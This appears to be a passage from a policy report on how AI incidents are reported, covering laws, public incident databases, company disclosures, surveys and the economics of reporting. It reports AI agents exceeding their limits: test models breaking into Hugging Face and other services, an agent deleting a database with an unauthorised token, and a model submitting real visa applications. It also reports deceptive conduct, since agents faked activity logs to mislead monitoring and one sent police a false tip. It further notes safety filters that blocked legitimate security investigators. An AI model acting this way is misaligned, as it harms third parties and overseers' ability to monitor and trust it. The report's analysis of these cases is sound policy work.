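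The new law may still help the insurer discover errors. When a covered system contributes to an adverse decision, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the consumer can ask for a human review. If a policyholder asks for one, the review could reveal that the claims handler relied on a wrong summary.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's experience shows how hard it is to report an AI failure without knowing whose AI is involved, though the company was not using these models as a customer.

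Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion. The company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had contained the attack and informed law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. It knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used.

OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity on its side. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face was already containing and investigating the intrusion by the time the two companies' teams connected. Neither company specified in its announcement who contacted whom. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It later found that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, and it promised to notify the owners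 of affected services directly.

It is hard to judge whether OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face sooner. OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the models' behaviour. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators could examine only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

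Hugging Face discovered one failure as a customer. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to a model it could run on its own servers, and sent feedback to the companies whose models had refused. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams fuller access to its models. Hugging Face didn't name those companies, so OpenAI may have been responding to the break-in rather than the feedback. An ordinary customer with the same complaint could hardly expect such a quick solution.

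#### Why California did not require a report

At a hearing in August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. The table compares the public facts with the four kinds of critical safety incident.

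| Part of the definition | How the break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight is on the list, but the known harm was far too small |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but there was no reported injury |
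| Deception of the developer | Possibly |

The last part is the most debatable. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to deceive OpenAI's monitoring. SB 53 exempts deception in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption didn't apply. The deception would still have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't specify how to judge that.

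Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the break-in, so officials can investigate an incident even if nobody had to report it.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. The office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

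#### What GovAI concludes

GovAI concludes that current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report such incidents, that outsiders investigate them, or that other developers learn from them. The public heard about recent cases mainly through voluntary disclosures, independent research and government testing. GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Require reports of near misses.
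2. Include incidents during training, testing and a developer's internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
4. Make it easier to trace an AI agent to its source.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

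Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face most directly, because the company could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it found the intruder. Tracing would matter less to the insurer, which can at least ask its vendor whose model the assistant uses. The insurer would gain more from the data rule if lawmakers extended it to records of customers' use.

GovAI focuses on dangerous behaviour by advanced models, and its recommendations might not produce reports about insurance summaries. They also don't specifically require developers to warn business customers. A lesson shared "across industry" might reach competing developers but not the companies that use their products.

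### Late warnings in Australia and Philadelphia

Organisations outside the supply chain can also wait a long time for a warning. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Evidently, AI vendors can have trouble finding the right address for a report, just as the insurer did.

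In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the problem. A legal deadline like California's, which starts when the developer discovers an incident, would not have shortened that period. Faster detection would have helped, and so would a way for the police to recognise that the tip came from an AI system and find out whose it was.

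### Federal measures in October 2026

The White House began to demand disclosure after another of Anthropic's tests went wrong. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website. Anthropic reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. This is a strong political demand, but it lacks the clear legal basis of a statute. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer describes this as a channel for AI labs, so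 business customers may not be able to use it.

The next day, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause.

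The practices also cover near misses and create channels for sharing information about both with the three agencies. Developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

The PocketOS deletion resembles a control incident, since the agent used a token that nobody had given it for that task. But the practices cover training and testing, and the deletion happened during a customer's daily work. The insurer's assistant is even further outside their scope because it only wrote a wrong sentence.

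### The dispute over wider reporting

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should cover the whole supply chain. New York's law applies to models that took enormous computing power to train, but an agent's danger also depends on its tools, its freedom to act and where people use it. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may be unable to see incidents. If the insurer's vendor ran such a model on its own servers, the developer would have no record of the wrong summaries, so only the vendor or the insurer could report them.

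There is also a good argument for including near misses. An accident shows one way a system can fail, while many near misses can show which safeguards keep failing and which keep working. Hoefer adds that records of near misses would help testers, standards bodies and insurers judge which precautions reduce risk.

The main practical objection is the burden. If 10,000 business customers each sent a state agency one report a month, the agency would receive 120,000 a year, mostly about errors it couldn't fix. A law could reduce this number by sending reports of ordinary errors to vendors and requiring vendors to report only serious harm or clear patterns. Vendors would still have to sort the reports, which would be harder for a small software company than for OpenAI. According to its preamble, SB 53 has a narrow scope partly to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

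Burdens can also affect competition. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. Its requested changes included stronger security requirements throughout a model's development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening its competitors. Both could be true, so lawmakers should judge each proposed duty by what it would reveal and how much it would burden smaller companies.

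Whether reports should be confidential is harder to decide. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer points out that a prosecutor or someone suing the company could also use this information. Companies may therefore write less candid reports, or avoid investigating too closely. Confidentiality reduces this problem, as would the legal protections that GovAI wants to try, but confidential reports don't help other customers whose systems have the same flaw.

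A state could require a developer to give investigators a detailed confidential report and send customers a short notice with the affected model versions, the dates and any precautions. The developer's lawyers would probably still object, since customers would learn from the notice when to start looking for losses.

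## What do public databases and company disclosures reveal?

A business customer that gets no warning from its vendor or the state can still search public records for failures like its own. Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, and publicly traded companies must disclose problems that could matter to investors. Neither kind of record is likely to mention an ordinary business failure, such as an assistant that misstates policy exclusions.

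### Four public collections

The AI Incident Database consists of public documents, mostly news articles. Anyone can submit one through a web form, and an editor reviews it. The database lists only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor, and credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, almost ten times as many as the next named person.

Atherton and McGregor require harm or near harm involving AI, a specific event, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. They prefer primary documents such as court filings, but accept a first-hand social media post if there is no other direct evidence. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) counted 1,597 incidents in the database on July 27, 2026.

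Since December 2022, companies involved in an incident have been able to submit their own account to the database. *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022) promised that the website would praise companies that did. But Longpre and colleagues found that the database does not forward the reports it receives to other organisations, so a company may have to find the entry about it on its own.

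The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automatic. It takes its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither, and write the summaries. The OECD does not verify the articles, and its published method has no step for contacting the companies involved. The OECD plans to accept submissions from the public and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

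The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards it adds each day, 10 and 30. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives an average of about 330 a month in 2025, or about 11 a day, which fits better with the lower figure.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies mainly on news and accepts public submissions. Its definition of an incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers only an event that "becomes public", so it excludes any failure that a business keeps to itself, however harmful.

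The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and sorts them by cause and type of harm, so adding the two totals would count the same incidents twice.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Public documents, mostly news | News | Public documents, mostly news | AI Incident Database |
| Who selects them | Human editors | Language models | Human editors | The database's editors; MIT adds categories |
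| Entry rule | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual or plausible harm | A sudden public event that causes or could cause harm | Same as the database |
| Size | 1,597 incidents in July 2026 | About 330 added a month in 2025 | Hundreds of incidents in 2025 | Depends on the database |
| Contact with the company | Company can submit a response; reports are not passed on | No step for this in the published method | Reports are not passed on | Company can respond through the database |

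### The OECD's 29 criteria

These collections are hard to compare because they record different things. Perset and colleagues drew up 29 criteria that any country or organisation could use to describe an incident. They began with 88 criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, AI classification system and product recall portal. They kept those that appeared in at least three of the four and added others they considered essential. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory.

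According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD asks people filing reports whether the AI system caused the harm directly or only contributed to it. They can specify human error, misuse or overreliance on the system, and describe failures in the data, the model or the system as a whole. They are also asked how independently the system acted and which groups it affected, and can select businesses as one of those groups.

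The insurer could say who was affected and whether its staff relied too much on the summaries, but not much about the model.

The criteria also describe the supply chain poorly. The OECD asks whether several AI systems interacted, which is different from asking whether several companies supplied one system. The claims assistant may count as a single system even though three companies supply parts of it, so a correct answer could still leave a reader unsure which of the three has to act. This is partly because Perset and colleagues wanted to help governments recognise patterns and risky systems. They offer no guidance on how to correct a failure.

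### Failures that stay inside businesses

An AI failure at a business can enter a news-based collection only after an outsider learns of it, recognises that AI was involved and persuades a journalist that it is interesting. Suppose the insurer's audit finds 40 wrongly refused claims. The insurer reopens them, pays the policyholders and asks its vendor to correct the prompt. The policyholders know only that the insurer changed its mind. The delay in payment clearly harmed them, but nobody outside the two companies knows of an AI failure to submit to the collection.

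The deletion of PocketOS's database became widely known because its founder chose to write about it. Most companies would rather not tell customers about lost bookings.

Even when a failure is public, AI's role in it may be hidden. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week, including one that lasted six hours. Internal documents described a "trend of incidents" connected to changes staff had made with help from generative AI. Amazon said publicly that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal page. Without the internal documents, outsiders would have had little reason to question how many of the outages involved AI.

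Atherton and McGregor also normally exclude service outages from the database, even if thousands of users complain, unless someone documents a serious consequence such as a large financial loss. That is sensible for a database of harms, but it means a customer can't use it to find out how reliable a vendor's service is.

The remaining entries disproportionately involve famous companies and dramatic events. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries and English-language news, and to underrepresent harm inside private organisations. A lack of entries about insurance therefore isn't evidence that insurers' AI tools work well.

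### Why a count is not a failure rate

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI-related incidents had risen 50% year over year. Reports can rise by that much even while AI systems become more reliable, as in the invented figures below.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that businesses give to AI | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Harmful failures per 1,000 tasks | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful failures | 1,000 | 750 |
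| Share that reaches the news | 2% | 4% |
| Incidents in the database | 20 | 30 |

The failure rate halves and the number of failures falls by a quarter, yet the database grows faster in the second year because journalists have become more interested in AI. If they had covered 2% of failures in both years, the count would have fallen from 20 to 15. A rise in failures can also go unnoticed. If failures doubled to 2,000 while coverage fell to 1%, the database would again record 20 incidents.

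Media interest in AI incidents shifts over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some took up a shrinking share, and others came and went.

How the databases are run also affects their totals. A database that depends heavily on one editor will grow more slowly when that editor is busy. Editors also add old incidents, so a jump in entries in one month may reflect events from years ago. The OECD changed how it classifies news in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. A long-running scandal could therefore be counted several times.

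Incident counts are also an unreliable way to compare vendors. Chincholikar and Chawla matched 86 of the 307 incidents they studied to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 35 to Microsoft. This doesn't show that Google's AI fails more often, because Alphabet also owns YouTube and the robotaxi company Waymo, and its products have billions of users. Atherton and McGregor advise against treating counts as safety rates unless the researcher knows how much people used each system and accounts for the bias in coverage.

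The insurer's weekly test claims are much better for this purpose, because the insurer knows how many summaries it checked. The database can offer examples. If another insurer's assistant confused two exclusions and the case reached a court, the insurer can add similar policies to its own tests.

### How companies respond in public

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. Editors had tagged 163 source documents, covering 48 incidents, as responses. By the database's own definition, a response is an official public statement from an organisation that allegedly built or used the system. Only five of the documents qualified. (The paper gives the total as 64 at one point, but five out of 163 fits its finding that 97% fell short.)

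Many of the others described what victims, parents or lawmakers had done. Some quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist, and these statements often blamed someone else. In one case, a system that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made many more errors than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adapt the system to their own practice. The insurer's vendor could make a similar argument about a badly scanned policy, and that argument might be correct.

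The official responses included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release, and a security company's report on a robot that collided with a toddler. Both companies said they intended to learn from the incidents, but Richards and colleagues found nothing specific about what the companies had learned or would do differently.

Richards and colleagues also looked at language models developed by large technology companies and deployed by other businesses or individuals. This group is the most similar to the insurer's case, and it had no responses. The businesses may have received private explanations, since a vendor has little reason to publish what it tells one customer.

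Weak evidence suggests that organisations get better treatment than individuals. When Microsoft's AI harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month, whereas the Tay incident led only to a blog post. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and with so few cases, we can't tell whether the response depended on who was harmed, the kind of harm, or the year.

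*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined a different set of 202 privacy and ethics incidents and similarly found that AI developers and users reported too little. Neither study can detect a company that fixed its product without saying so, and neither counts good explanations of minor failures. For example, Anthropic's postmortems about Claude concerned poor performance that would not normally qualify as an incident.

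### What companies tell investors

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 companies listed on US stock exchanges. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the passages were generic. Customers can't tell from a warning such as "AI may produce inaccurate results" whether the company's AI has already done so.

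Chincholikar and Chawla tested whether actual incidents appear in such filings. From 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated between 2019 and 2026, they identified 307 that involved 21 US-listed companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and announcements of major events over the next 12 months. They published their definitions and data, and fixed the main analysis in advance so they could not adjust it to suit the results.

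| Strongest disclosure within 12 months | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the other 194.

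The disclosed incidents mostly involved large costs or legal trouble. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. No filing mentioned any of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI, or any lawsuit related to them.

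The companies did not necessarily break any rules, because US securities law mainly requires them to disclose *material* information, which a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A refused claim can be a disaster for a family without affecting the share price. Material cybersecurity incidents have their own disclosure rule, but AI incidents had no equivalent during the study period.

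The result is fairly robust within these limits. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure and found nothing their searches had missed, though with a sample of that size the miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. Extending the search to 24 months made no difference. Coders disagreed about all three incidents in the legal category, so the figure of four is more reliable than the total of seven. Four companies accounted for 238 of the 307 incidents, but even without the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of incidents had no specific disclosure.

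What the result means for model developers is less clear. The study excluded 243 incidents involving private companies, a group that included OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. In 58 of the incidents it covered, the listed company had developed the system but not deployed it, and none of these received a specific disclosure. With only seven disclosures in the whole sample, this could easily be chance. The study also left out earnings calls, company blogs and press releases outside the filings, so companies may have disclosed some of the "missing" incidents there. All of the incidents were public in some form, since the database includes only public incidents.

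### Whether database entries change products

It is hard to find a vendor that changed a product because of a database entry. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, reviews what the AI Incident Database has achieved since he began work on it in 2018. He mentions news coverage, research and the database's influence on the OECD's reporting framework. He believes the database has helped thousands of researchers, teachers and engineers build safer systems, but he doesn't name a product that changed.

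It is hard to tell whether database entries lead vendors to make changes, because an entry usually follows news coverage. Railway extended its grace period for deletions within days of the PocketOS founder's widely read post, so a database entry about the event can't explain much of that change. Richards and colleagues describe how Detroit's police changed their use of facial recognition after three false arrests, but a successful lawsuit is a more likely reason than a database. A better test would use incidents that editors added years later, when the publicity had faded. If vendors often made changes soon after those entries appeared, the database would be a plausible cause.

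Entries also tend to lack the detail an engineer needs. News articles rarely describe prompts, settings or model versions. Richards and colleagues point to an exception, a fatal self-driving car crash in which one researcher identified 24 sources of risk. He could do so because public investigators had examined the crash and published their findings, whereas nobody conducts a comparable investigation when a claims assistant misreads a policy.

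The evidence for educational benefits is better. Richards and colleagues cite a study in which students on a machine learning course understood AI harms better and felt more urgency about them after using the database. This may eventually affect the products those students build, but it won't help customers who have a faulty product now.

### Closed sharing schemes

McGregor concedes that companies and governments have not contributed their own incident records as he had hoped. One alternative is to let companies share information without publishing it.

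According to Anti-Corruption Report, the US research organisation MITRE runs a scheme that encourages companies to confidentially report malicious acts such as tampering with a model, feeding it corrupted data or cloning a voice. Longpre and colleagues found that MITRE shares reports with other organisations but does not publish them, the reverse of what the AI Incident Database does. A company unwilling to describe an attack publicly might still report it to MITRE, and others could then prepare for the same attack.

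The insurer would gain less from the scheme. Longpre and colleagues say it covers all kinds of incident, but the scheme's examples are attacks, and organisations that join to learn about attacks may not care about water damage clauses. The form has 15 required fields, which is a lot of work for a claims department. Confidentiality also makes the scheme hard to judge, because outsiders can't see how many failures companies report or whether anyone fixes them.

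Security is the easier place to start, and McGregor recommends that governments begin there too. Governments already have ways of sharing information about vulnerabilities, while powerful companies are likely to resist the collection of records that could make them liable for harm. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, is more ambitious. It would define a wide range of terms, including failures and hazards as well as security incidents, and seek a path towards federal reporting.

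For companies, McGregor suggests an even more closed arrangement. Each company would collect its own incidents, and its lawyers would turn them into engineering requirements without adding to its legal risk. Many companies already have complaints and bug reports they could use. If the insurer's vendor followed this approach, it could require every summary to quote the exact wording of an exclusion, which would benefit its own customers. The model developer and other vendors using the same model would still not know why the requirement was necessary.

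## Why do many failures go unreported?

Most large businesses that use AI seem to have had a failure in the past year, yet few of those failures appear in public records. Some are never reported outside the department where they happened. The vendor could have learned from them, but a customer often has little to gain by reporting them.

### How common failures are inside businesses

Three in four organisations had an AI failure in the past year, according to a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine markets by BSI, Britain's national standards body (*Human by Design*, 2026). BSI's summary doesn't define "failure", so the figure could cover anything from a wrong sentence in a draft to a stolen database. Only 47% of the businesses had a formal process for managing AI incidents (Mills, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, 2026).

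IBM's survey covered larger organisations, all with at least 1,000 employees. In September 2026, the polling company Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year, according to IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026). *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that IBM counted "an agent failure, data exposure, AI-driven decision error, or AI security breach" as an incident. A wrongly refused insurance claim would probably count as a decision error.

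Of the organisations where an incident reached senior leaders, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that the other 60% may have retrained staff or changed their software instead.

The 80% figure is a share of organisations, not incidents, so an insurer that had 50 incidents and told its board about one would count towards it. In a separate survey of 2,000 technology executives (IBM, 2026), the average organisation had 54 incidents in a year in which an AI agent did something unintended or harmful and a person had to correct it. Respondents classed 17% of these as high severity, meaning they took more than four hours to contain. That leaves about 45 less severe incidents per organisation, though a few companies with very many incidents could have raised the average.

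### What the surveys can and cannot show

Survey results depend heavily on the question. In a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers for the software company Dataiku, 31% had seen an AI agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, according to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). In contrast, 98% of 100 UK firms told the consultancy EY that they had lost money because of AI-related risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk*. EY's risks included high energy use, which is a cost of AI but probably not a failure that a customer would report.

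The sponsors also benefit if executives worry about AI governance, because BSI offers training and certification and IBM sells AI systems and consulting. This may influence which questions they ask and which answers they publicise, though it doesn't make their figures wrong.

Executives may not know what happens lower in their organisations, either. Virtana's *When AI Factories Fail* (2026), another vendor survey, found that executives rated their organisation's ability to diagnose AI failures nearly twice as highly as engineers did. Executives also can't count failures that nobody noticed or mentioned. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* warns that its figures may be too low because they include only breaches that organisations could identify and were willing to report, a weakness that surveys of AI failures share.

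The published results of these surveys do not appear to include how often customers told vendors about failures, so the share of failures that go unreported is unknown. An older survey by BCG (2023) and MIT Sloan Management Review found that 55% of AI failures came from third-party tools, which suggests that vendors had plenty to learn from customers.

### Why failures stay inside the customer

The insurer can't report a failure until a claims handler tells someone about it. In 2025, only 32% of organisations had a process for logging problems with AI tools or flagging inaccuracies, and 29% had one for managing AI incidents, according to AI Data Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis*. The 47% figure for 2026 suggests an improvement, but BSI polled a different sample.

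Some employees also soften bad news or keep it from their superiors. IT Brief UK reports that in a survey about transformation and AI projects, 24% of British respondents said people soften bad news as it moves up the chain, and 23% said staff stay quiet about programmes they believe are failing. Those answers concern whole projects, not single errors, but a manager who has promised that an AI claims assistant will save money has a similar reason to play down its mistakes.

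Some employees would also have to admit to breaking a rule in order to report a failure. Some leaders in BSI's 2026 poll said they used unapproved AI tools because the tools helped them meet deadlines. A claims handler who pasted a claim into such a tool can't easily report the tool's error without revealing that they put the claim there.

Even when managers know about a failure, it may be nobody's job to contact the vendor. In IBM's September survey, 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026) reports that they disagreed about who should answer for an AI agent's bad results. Only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer.

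### Why customers don't tell the vendor

A written report shows what the customer knew and when. If the insurer tells its vendor in March that the assistant misstates exclusions but keeps using it until June, a policyholder's lawyer could ask why. The vendor could also cite the report as evidence that the insurer didn't do the output checks its contract requires. Wei and Heim describe a similar conflict in reporting to regulators. A voluntary system meant to help everyone learn will not work if the people who should report expect fines. They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs.

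Uncertainty about who would pay also discourages reporting. In IBM's September survey, 20% of executives thought that the customer and supplier should share liability in proportion when an AI system causes serious harm, and 33% wanted legal or contractual standards for vendors' liability. Until such standards exist, a cautious lawyer may advise the insurer to say as little as possible. Silence gives only limited protection, though, because the corrected summaries and the handlers' emails still exist and a court might see them.

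Publicity is a smaller risk if the report is private and confidentiality terms cover it. But the insurer can't be sure that the vendor won't name it to other customers, and if policyholders found out, they might start to question every refusal.

Reporting a failure also takes time, because someone has to confirm the error, rule out the insurer's own documents as the cause, remove personal data and answer the vendor's questions. If each report takes 20 hours, reporting all 54 incidents in IBM's average would take 1,080 hours, more than half of one employee's working year. Businesses often don't find time to examine suppliers' AI even when it worries them. The insurer QBE found that three in four UK firms were worried about cyber risks from suppliers that use AI, but only 28% had moved to audit those systems, according to Araullo, in *UK firms race to adopt AI faster than they can govern it*.

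Reporting a failure seems pointless if the vendor is unlikely to act. Most vendors don't have to fix a wrong answer, or even reply, and it is often unclear which company in the supply chain caused the error. Customers who expect no response send fewer reports, so the vendor sees no pattern and has less reason to act, which confirms the customers' expectations.

A workaround removes much of the remaining incentive to report a failure. If the insurer tells its handlers to read every water damage clause themselves, the wrong refusals stop and the pressure to report them goes away. The extra reading costs money every week, but perhaps no single department notices the total.

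Finally, many people regard errors as a normal part of using AI. In Paligo's *AI errors hitting business finances and delaying projects globally* (2026), seven in ten respondents said they saw materially wrong AI answers or actions at least once a month. Staff who see errors that often probably stop asking whether a new one is unusual. Vendors encourage this attitude when they tell customers to expect mistakes and check every output. The advice is sensible, but it can easily lead customers to conclude that the vendor already knows about the error they just found.

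### A report that costs $2,000

Even a customer with nothing to fear may lose money by reporting a failure. In an invented example, an insurer spends $2,000 on a good report (20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour). The vendor then fixes the flaw, which saves the insurer $500 and 300 other customers $500 each.

Together, the 301 customers save $150,500, about 75 times the cost of the report. But the insurer pays the whole cost and receives only $500 of the benefit, so it loses $1,500. Economists call the benefit to the other customers a *positive externality*, a gain for people who had no part in the decision. If each of the other 300 customers paid the insurer $6, the insurer would gain $300 overall and each of them would still gain $494. They don't pay because they don't know about the insurer or the flaw.

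The table shows how the insurer's result changes if one thing in the example changes. An avoided penalty counts as a gain.

| Change | Cost to the insurer | Gain to the insurer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $500 | Loses $1,500 |
| The insurer already has a free workaround | $2,000 | $0 | Loses $2,000 |
| The vendor fixes only one reported flaw in four | $2,000 | $125 on average | Loses $1,875 |
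| Legal advice adds $1,000 | $3,000 | $500 | Loses $2,500 |
| The product collects most of the evidence automatically | $400 | $500 | Gains $100 |
| The vendor gives a $1,600 credit for a confirmed flaw | $2,000 | $2,100 | Gains $100 |
| The contract sets a $5,000 penalty for silence, and the vendor detects 20% of cases | $2,000 | $1,500 on average | Loses $500 |
| The same penalty, but the vendor detects 50% of cases | $2,000 | $3,000 on average | Gains $1,000 |

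As the vendor becomes less likely to repair the failure, the insurer loses its reason to report long before reporting stops being worthwhile for customers overall. Counting the benefit to all 301 customers, the report is worth making as long as the chance of a repair exceeds about 1.3%.

Cutting the cost of a report is probably the best change, because it saves work instead of moving the expense to someone else. A button that attached the prompt, the documents and the model version could remove most of the 20 hours of work. But even if a report cost $400, the insurer would gain $100 by reporting and $500 if another customer reported first, so every customer would still have a reason to wait.

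Rewards depend on the vendor being willing to pay. The flaw costs its customers $150,500, but standard contracts leave most of that loss with them, so the vendor saves little by preventing it. The vendor's main reason to pay is to keep those customers. If the repair persuades one customer to renew a $10,000 subscription, a $1,600 credit is probably a good investment. A vendor that pays only the first reporter makes the reward less certain. If the insurer has a 50% chance of being first, its expected reward is $800, and it still loses $700 on average.

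A penalty for not reporting works only if someone can enforce it. In this example, the vendor would have to detect more than 30% of the cases in which a customer stayed silent, but it usually can't see whether a handler noticed an error. A duty to report could still help, because many companies would obey a clear contract term without calculating their chances of being caught. But a harsh penalty might lead some of them to stop looking for errors, since they can't report errors they don't know about.

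### When silence is reasonable

More reports are not always better. If all 301 customers found the flaw and each spent $2,000 on a full report, together they would spend $602,000 to save $150,500. A second report might confirm that the flaw is widespread, but the 200th would add almost nothing.

The vendor also has to read the reports. If a vendor had 1,000 customers and each sent 54 reports a year, it would receive 54,000. Reading them at half an hour each would take 27,000 hours, or the work of about 15 full-time employees. A small software company could not afford that, and a serious report might wait for weeks behind trivial ones. AI tools that draft reports would reduce the customer's work, but they also make it easy to send poor reports, as GitHub found with its bounty programme.

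If the vendor accepted only incidents that meet IBM's definition of severe, the 54,000 reports would fall to about 9,200, which fewer than three employees could read. But that definition depends on how long an incident takes to contain. A handler can correct a misstated exclusion in a minute, so the vendor would never hear about a flaw that affects every insurer it serves. A better filter would also consider whether the error recurs and how much harm it could do if nobody caught it.

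Sometimes the insurer is right not to report. It may have caused the error itself with a bad scan, or the vendor may already have announced a fix. An odd sentence that harmed nobody and doesn't recur in 50 reruns is probably not worth 20 hours of work. The flaw may also be too rare. If it affected only two other customers, fixing it would save them and the insurer $1,500 in total, less than the cost of the report. If it affected more than three others, reporting it would be worthwhile for the group.

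The insurer can't know how many other customers are affected, but the vendor may be able to find out, so it makes sense to divide the work. The insurer could first send a few lines with the type of error, the date it began and the number of test claims that failed. If this takes half an hour, it costs the insurer $50, which its own benefit would justify if the chance of a repair is above 10%. The vendor would ask for full evidence only if other customers sent similar reports or the possible harm was serious, and it could pay for the extra work.

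Vendors could also reduce duplicates by publishing a list of known flaws. A customer that recognised its problem could add itself with one click, and the vendor would learn how many customers were affected. Some vendors would hesitate to publish the list because competitors and lawyers would read it too.

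## What can be learned from reporting in other industries?

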